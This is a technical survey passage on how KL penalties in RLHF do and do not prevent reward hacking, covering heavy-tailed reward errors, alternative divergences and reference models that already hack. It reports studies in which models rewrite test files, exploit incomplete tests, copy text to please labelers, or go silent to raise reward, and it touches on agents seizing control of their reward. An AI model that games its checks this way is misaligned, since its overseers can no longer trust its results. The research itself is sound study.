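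Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats, about 300 times as much. But it can make an output at most 1,000 times more likely, so this output would appear at most once in a billion responses and add at most 0.001 to the expected reward. A policy with a smaller KL divergence can therefore exploit a rare error a million times more often.

With a light tail, such extreme scores are too rare to exploit cheaply. Suppose a policy adds 1 point to its expected reward by producing an output of reward $t$ with frequency $1/t$. The cost depends on how likely that output was under the reference:

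| Reward *t* | New frequency | KL if the reference probability is *t*⁻³ (nats) | KL if the reference probability is *e*⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000027 | 1.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same gain in reward with less KL divergence by shifting toward rarer and more extreme outputs, and the divergence required approaches zero. With an exponential tail, the divergence required approaches 1 nat per point of reward gained, so a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

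The small, well-aimed changes that Gao and colleagues mention don't require extreme scores. The divergence is an average over prompts as well as responses. If a policy answers one prompt in 1,000 with something the reference would write once in a billion attempts, and otherwise matches the reference, the average divergence is again about 0.02 nats, and whether that response matters depends on the prompt.

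### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the example. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ points or more to the expected reward. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t) \ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of scoring above $t$ under the reference policy. In a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution over finished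 texts by adjusting its token probabilities.

A companion theorem shows that if a reward is light-tailed, a small enough divergence permits only a small change in its expected value. Suppose the true reward is light-tailed but the reward model's errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an enormous proxy reward but almost no divergence from the reference, so their true reward is about the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the theorem shows only a failure to improve the true reward, not harm.

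The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. An output with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear among 2 million training samples, so training could reach it only by first reinforcing more common outputs that resemble it. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. But bounding a reward can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent whose reward is capped for large profits and losses has no incentive to increase profits or limit losses beyond the caps.

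Their positive result assumes that the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true reward has no upper limit. As β falls towards zero, the expected true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit. The reason is that the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. With independence, the error factor has no effect on the distribution of true reward. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, or there is no optimal policy when β is small.)

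This is an odd result to cite in defence of a penalty, because the weakest penalty is best in this case. A moderate penalty is best only if errors and true reward are related in a harmful way, as in the example with three answers, where the most overrated answer was also the worst. Kwa and colleagues suspect such a relation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the true reward fell even though reward models generally appear to be light-tailed.

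Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward is not an adequate substitute for requiring it to be independent of the true reward. In an example from the paper, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then mostly selects outputs in this middle range with large errors. The paper says the average true reward approaches 0, but it actually approaches 1, because outputs near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach a given proxy score. With either limit, the true reward stops improving while the proxy continues to rise.

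### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normally distributed, but the distribution of Starling's scores for the random strings was ambiguous.

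Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to break language models' safeguards. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of reward. Picking the best of 1.7 million responses would give the same KL divergence and should gain far more reward.

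These results are only partly reassuring about the two reward models. A sample of 16,000 responses contains almost no information about outputs with a probability of $10^{-12}$, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A light-tailed proxy also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training from human feedback. Their theorems show that a small divergence does not guarantee any gain in true reward when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. With light-tailed errors, high true reward is guaranteed only if the errors are independent of the true reward, which is probably not the case for real reward models. The penalty may still contribute, but something else must account for part of the success, such as training's limited search or reward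 models that are better than the worst case.

### Squaring the ratio

One repair is to change the divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the output that went from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$, this is $10^{-3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{6}$, compared with 0.02 for KL. The corresponding limit on error comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

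$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g)\;\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

This limit requires only that the gap have a finite variance under the reference, as it does for many heavy-tailed distributions. In the example, the variance is $10^{-12} \times 10^{12} = 1$, so the limit is 1,000, which is exactly how much the average gap grew. Keeping the chi-squared divergence below 1 would limit the output to about one in a million responses and its contribution to the average gap to 1 point.

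The variance is hard to measure, though. A developer who labelled a million reference outputs would almost certainly miss the one output that accounts for nearly all the variance, and so would estimate it to be near zero.

Huang and colleagues use a version of this inequality for learned rewards, replacing the variance with the reward model's mean squared error on pairs of reference outputs. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. For a response that has become 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is only 6.9, while the ratio is 1,000. If rewards span a range of $R$, the optimal policy under χPO can make no response more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference, while the KL penalty allows up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. Like a quantilizer's cap, the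 χPO limit helps only against hacks that are rare under the reference.

One of their examples compares the KL penalty with the combined penalty that χPO uses. A prompt has a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two rare answers, with true rewards of 1 and 0, each have a reference probability of 0.5%. Neither appears in the data, and the reward model swaps their rewards. All other answers have a true reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the bad rare answer 60% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.20, below the reference's 0.255. The optimal policy under the combined penalty gives that answer 3% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.47. Tuning β to about 0.22 would raise the KL policy's expected reward to 0.42, much closer to the combined penalty's result.

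Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the reference covers well. They assume that the reference generated the compared responses, that preferences follow the usual pairwise model with rewards bounded by $R$, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The error shrinks as the data grow but contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from data.

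In tests on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally at a standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With one pass and β reduced to 0.005, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. χPO's advantage in these tests was more its tolerance of badly chosen settings than a higher best result. Some of that tolerance is expected, because the same β constrains the policy more strongly in χPO.

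The Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order, fall between KL and a strict cap on the probability ratio. At order 1 they equal KL, at order 2 $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$, and as the order grows they approach the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. In the one-in-a-trillion example, these three values are 0.02, 13.8 and 20.7 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy tails that fall like $e^{-t^{\theta}}$, with θ below 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on individual tokens, higher orders kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did.

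### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* starts from something a developer might measure, the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Let $\Delta$ stand for a policy's gain over the base policy and σ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If ρ is positive, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

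If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certain to improve on the reference policy. In the example with three answers, the policy for β = 1 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.44. The theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.043, and the actual gain is 0.048. At β = 0.5 the chi-squared divergence is 40 and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain, which is correct because that policy is worse than the reference. From β = 1 to β = 0.5, KL divergence grows by a factor of about 12 and chi-squared divergence by a factor of 91.

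Using the theorem requires an accurate estimate of ρ. In this example, the proxy matches the true reward exactly except on the hack, which appears once in 1,000 attempts and lowers ρ from 1 to 0.70. A developer who labels 100 reference outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no hack. The estimated correlation would then be 1, and the theorem would appear to justify training with no penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, so it too depends on a correlation under the reference policy.

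### Distance between visited states

The divergence in this theorem compares two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This is different from comparing only the actions the policies choose in a given situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, but they can differ greatly when a policy takes many steps, because its early actions affect which situations it reaches later.

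*Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a policy that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient, with a proxy reward that prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

The experiments compared penalties on both kinds of distance. These are median true rewards over five runs, with the traffic and glucose scores in thousands:

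| Penalty | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
| Base policy, untrained | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |

For glucose control, penalties on actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the base policy, while penalties on visited states improved on it greatly. Changing from KL to chi-squared made much less difference, and for the chatbot the difference was within the variation between runs. The team chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward it produced, which a developer could not do. The distribution of states a policy visits also has no simple formula, so the method has to train a second network to estimate the divergence, and the theorem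 doesn't cover that network's errors.

Measuring the KL divergence between the distributions of states that two policies visit doesn't remove the problem with heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a policy can visit an extremely overrated state rarely enough to keep this divergence small too.

### Distance in the reward model's features

All these divergences compare probabilities, so they count a harmless change of wording as a departure. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose measuring distance inside the reward model instead. They train the reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, or features, that retains what predicts human preference and discards the rest. They then compare a response's features $h$ with those of the SFT model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

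$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to how much that feature normally varies. A shift of 1 counts as 10 along a feature whose standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.5 along one whose standard deviation is 2. During reinforcement learning, the method penalizes responses at a large distance, so a policy can rephrase its answers freely as long as their features remain typical.

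In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were consistently outliers in this space, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed near those of the SFT model. They also use the share of outliers as a warning sign during training, which could help a developer decide when to stop without seeing the true reward.

This comes closer than KL to what premise 3 requires, because it measures how unusual a response is in the reward model's features. But it works only if hacked responses have unusual features. The compression discards information that did not help predict preferences in the training data, which may include the detail that distinguishes a hack from a good answer. A fluent false statement could then have the same features as a true one and receive the same penalty. The evidence does not rule this out, because GPT-4 identified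 the hacked responses and would have missed any that fooled it.

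## When the reference policy can already hack

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy discourages a hack only to the extent that the hack is unlikely under the reference. Premise 4 therefore requires hacks to be rare in the reference's outputs, and a short calculation shows how rare.

### The distance to constant hacking

Suppose that the reference hacks with total probability $p$ on some prompt. A second policy always hacks, but chooses among the hacks in the same proportions as the reference does. It makes each hack $1/p$ times as likely and gives every other response a probability of zero. If $H$ is the set of hacks, then

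$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y \in H} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p} \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

No policy that always hacks can be closer to the reference than this one. We can check this by setting $q = 1$ in the earlier formula for raising a frequency from $p$ to $q$. If $p$ differs between prompts, the divergence is the average of $\ln(1/p)$ over the prompts.

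By this measure, a policy could hack constantly within the 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for descriptive text if the reference hacks once in about 400 samples, and within their 10-nat target for positive text if it hacks once in about 22,000. Training could easily find even the rarer hack, which would appear about 90 times in a run's 2 million continuations even if training didn't reinforce it. A policy that hacks only half the time diverges less, so it could stay within 10 nats even if the reference hacked once in two billion samples.

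With a fixed β instead of a target, the policy that always hacks beats the reference when its reward is more than $\beta \ln(1/p)$ higher. The table uses the two values of β from the 2019 summarisation experiments, where one point of reward equalled one standard deviation of the scores on the reference's outputs.

| Reference hacks once in | Distance to constant hacking (nats) | Reward gain needed at β = 0.1 | Reward gain needed at β = 0.03 |
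|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 22,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.41 |

Near the threshold, a small increase in the reward for hacking can also make the optimal policy hack much more often. If every hack scores the same amount above every other response, the optimal policy hacks about half the time at the threshold. At β = 0.1, another 0.3 points of reward raises this to 95%. At the same β, making hacks a thousand times rarer under the reference policy adds only 0.69 points to the reward they need to reach the threshold.

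A hack with a modest advantage in reward is enough to cause this problem if the reference occasionally produces it. The problem does not require the heavy-tailed errors behind catastrophic Goodhart.

### Summaries that copied

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 are an early example. With the penalty on, they copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though nobody had designed them to copy.

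The pretrained reference model already copied sometimes. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After training, these figures were 28.3% and 77.6%. This increase requires a KL divergence of at least 0.64 nats for the posts and 1.25 for the articles. At the β values used, the penalty for that much divergence is about 0.02 and 0.12 points of reward, respectively. The penalty for copying whole sentences may have been larger, but it clearly did not stop the model from copying more often.

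Labelers rewarded the copying. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with six for the pretrained model, so copying was partly a real improvement. But labelers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, which the team took as a sign that some labelers were checking for copying because it was quick. The fault lay in the labelers' judgements rather than in the reward model extrapolating too far from its training data, since it had learned from labels on the policy's own summaries. The reference policy could already copy, which made those judgements easy to exploit.

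When the team first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, reinforcement learning produced a policy that copied less, taking whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. Yet before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model had copied opening words about as often as the pretrained one, 1.5% of the time for Reddit posts and 9.4% for news. So how often the reference hacks isn't the only thing that matters. Perhaps the fine-tuned model's other summaries were good enough that copying gained less reward. The policy that copied less was also less accurate, with 11 of 30 summaries accurate for Reddit posts and 20 of 30 for news, and labelers preferred the one that copied more.

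### A reversed reward

A bug in the same project gave a more extreme result. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labelers liked least. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and training still kept the policy close to natural language. Presumably the first flip reversed the whole training signal, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty.

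The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that is going wrong.

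The penalty did what its formula requires. Gibberish is very far from the reference, but fluent text with a bad purpose may be only a few nats away. The team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, and it did so just as well when the reward was reversed, but it did not preserve the text's purpose.

### Staying near an imitator

The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate the people who wrote the demonstrations. Developers trust those people, or at least trust them not to do certain things, but the model only approximates them. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that staying close to the imitator doesn't keep a policy close to the people being imitated.

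Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation training makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ trusted). Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. For a policy that always takes the action, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is 5.3 nats and KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite.

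Cohen and colleagues show that even a careful imitator can't rule such actions out in a new situation. Their imitator is Bayesian, meaning it considers many hypotheses about how the people behave and weights each by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted the data. It uses Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs that make predictions, and each additional bit of length halves a program's prior weight.

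Some events have never happened before but are simple to describe, such as the first conversation dated 2040. For every hypothesis there is a twin that makes the same predictions until such an event, then predicts that the people will pursue the reward whatever the consequences. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, so the imitator gives all the twins together a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. By the $\ln(1/p)$ result, a policy that always behaves that way is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats from the imitator. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the distance is at most 13.9 nats.

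The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward, a procedure that searches for high-reward behaviour, and the amount of reward to aim for. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or on how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest new events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly.

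The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists nearby. This is a safety concern only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it only by seizing control of its own reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. The limit on KL also has to cover everything the agent does after the event, rather than each token. The bound depends heavily on the number of bits. If the search procedure and the other descriptions took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far more than anyone allows for a single response. An agent allowed 0.05 nats per token would still reach that total after about 14,000 tokens.

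### A teacher who says nothing

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward.

The team first tried the usual fixed penalty, but it was either outweighed by the reward from a high-reward strategy or so large that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation of up to 256 tokens, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

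The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations 84.7% of the time over those from the 10-nat agents and 88.7% of the time over those from the 20-nat agents.

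The agents used most of the divergence budget on the first few messages. After several silences, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

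They also point out that 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000, and doubt that even that share of real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who is talking to them. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral, though this is a guess about the data rather than a measurement. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy. The result has a more ordinary explanation than caution about new situations, which is that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their context. Either way, the policy incurred the KL penalty once for a change in behaviour that lasted the whole conversation.

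Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses about how trusted people act. If three hypotheses put an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as one of the leading hypotheses is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do, so any policy within a given distance of the imitator is within the same distance of the people. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the agent will sometimes stop and ask for help. Avoiding everything people might not do could also rule out much of what a more capable system could achieve.

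### Actions and outcomes

A question on the forum LessWrong, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, makes the case for the constraint, starting from a thought experiment about a device that grants wishes literally. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building and throws her clear. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions of this kind, but language models seldom do, and the question raises the possibility that limits on how far training changes the probabilities of actions are the reason. If training has rewarded carrying people out through the front door, a model under such limits is unlikely to try explosives, even if it predicts a high reward, unless something similar has worked before.

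The author adds that people really want a small change in outcomes, and that a small change in actions is only a substitute. A reply goes further, arguing that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, where it prevents gibberish, and does little to restrict long-term plans. A model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is a blatant hack.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when the divergence is summed over a whole response. An outcome depends only on the policy's actions and on chance events in the world, so the KL divergence between two policies' outcomes can never exceed the divergence between their complete sequences of actions. In this sense, closeness in actions does guarantee closeness in outcomes. For example, if the reference would cause an explosion once in a million attempts, a policy that always causes it must diverge from the reference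 by at least 13.8 nats.

But a total of 13.8 nats can go unnoticed when it is spread over a long text. Suppose an agent faces 14 decisions, and at each one the reference would pick either of two sensible options equally often. A policy that always picks the option leading towards a hack adds 0.69 nats of divergence per decision, or 9.7 nats in all. The reference would follow the same path only once in about 16,000 attempts, yet no single choice looks unusual. Written reasoning makes this easier, because once a model has argued at length for an exploit, using it is the likely next step even under the reference. The last and most harmful action then adds almost nothing to the divergence.

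The argument from untried strategies also applies mainly to limits on each update. The previous policy changes with every update, so a strategy that works once soon stops being new, whereas a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference keeps penalizing it.

### How often models hack before reinforcement learning

More capable reference models could weaken premise 4, because they may know more ways to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI survey (Rogero, 2026), finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. But the penalty depends on how likely the reference model is to hack, not just on whether it can. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared two open model families after fine-tuning them on examples of exploits. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a new set of exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS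 still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

A model also hacks more when it can't solve the task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, and found that models that almost never took them on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A more capable model may therefore hack less at a fixed difficulty, but developers tend to give more capable models harder problems.

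The clearest way for a reference policy to acquire a hack is through its training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the test file that checked the answers, so a model could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, mostly where o4-mini had failed to find a real answer. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but several started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a final cheating rate of 96%. Llama 3.1 8B resisted throughout. Developers normally use a fine-tuned model like these as the reference, and a check of its average behaviour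 would have found nothing wrong.

A reference policy can also learn to hack from earlier reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the same base that DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero would offer much less protection as a reference, because a policy that always hacks is 2.0 nats from it, compared with 5.1 nats from DeepSeek-V3. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), major model families have included reinforcement learning by default since DeepSeek-R1, so a developer who starts from a recent released model usually has a reference that was already trained with it.

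A reference policy that rarely hacks may still be close to hacking often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against incomplete tests and periodically questioned them about a fixed set of solutions. Before the models hacked often, they learned to predict what the tests would accept and to explain how to exploit the gaps. Switching to a complete set of tests stopped the hacking, but the models retained this knowledge and quickly resumed hacking when the researchers restored the incomplete tests.

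The effect of a hack's initial frequency is easiest to see in an artificial case. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of a single word. It recorded how often the word appeared before training and how many training steps it took for half the stories to contain it. The middle column of the table adds the distance from the starting model to one that always hacks.

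| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | ln(1/*p*) (nats) | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0.2 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 2.5 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 4.2 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 5.4 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 5.8 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 6.4 | more than 100 |

The rarer words took longer to spread, but all of them did, and "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates, since they come from one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

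With real hacks, the initial frequency of hacking is a weaker guide to how soon hacking becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes, and found that a policy that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. More attempts tended to make hacking start earlier, probably because they make a rare hack more likely to appear and earn a reward. The initial frequency therefore determines how heavily a hack is penalized, but isn't enough to predict when the hack will emerge in training.

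The penalty can work as intended when the reference doesn't hack. In coding experiments for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the initial model hacked in 0.0% of tests, and reinforcement learning without regularisation raised this to 49.8%. A strong enough KL penalty suppressed the hack, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the initial model's, so it prevented most of the useful learning.

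A reference policy that produces no hacks in 1,000 samples could still have a true hack rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a policy that always hacks could be only 5.8 nats from the reference. To show that constant hacking is outside a 10-nat budget, a developer would need to show that the reference hacks less than once in 22,000 samples, which would take about 66,000 samples without a hack. The result would hold only for the kind of task sampled. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), all the models rarely hacked on coding tests before reinforcement learning, but one of them hacked 23% of the time on School of Reward Hacks, a different set of tasks.

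## What the penalty is for when the reward is correct

A reference policy that can already hack is a problem only if the reward can be wrong. If a developer had a perfect reward, which gave every output the score it deserved, no output would score too highly. Premises 1 and 2 would then fail, and reward hacking would be no reason to stay near the reference. The main other possible reasons for a KL penalty are variety, stable training and keeping earlier abilities.

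### Variety

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) conclude in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty would still be useful if the reward were correct. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that nobody wants a language model that can write only one text, even if that text is the best.

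Suppose someone asks for a poem, and the reference is equally likely to write either of two poems with true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. A policy that only maximises reward writes the first poem every time. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the first poem are exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.11 to 1, so the policy writes it 52.5% of the time.

A reward that scores one output at a time can't encode a preference for variety, however accurate each score is, because variety is a property of many outputs together. A reward that scores whole batches could. The penalty supplies this missing preference, much as it supplied coherence in the style tasks of 2019.

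Variety matters less when people want only the best answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that this may be true of translation and summarisation, but argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is. Some methods, such as solving a problem several times and taking the most common answer, also need varied samples.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, all correct answers score the same, so a policy can maximise the reward without collapsing onto one of them. Training can still reduce variety. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models to reason, describes early runs in which the policy's entropy fell quickly and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The team changed PPO's clipping instead of adding a KL penalty. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012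 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further and kept entropy higher.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues also give a more general reason for the penalty. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution describes what seems likely before some evidence arrives. Multiplying it by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then rescaling, gives the posterior distribution. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form:

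$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y \mid x)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{prior}}\; \underbrace{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

The coefficient β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of one output over another by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Training brings the policy closer to the posterior, a process statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the equivalence was already known in research that treats control as inference.

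On this reading, the penalty specifies the prior distribution that the reward updates. Even a perfect reward needs a prior, so using the penalty doesn't imply distrust of the reward. An entropy bonus, for example, amounts to a uniform prior over strings of tokens. Even if $10^{100}$ of the more than $10^{234}$ possible 50-token responses were good, the others would outnumber them by at least $10^{134}$ to 1. At β = 0.1, the good responses would need a reward about 31 points higher than the rest to make up half of the optimal policy's output. A pretrained reference already gives most of those strings almost no probability.

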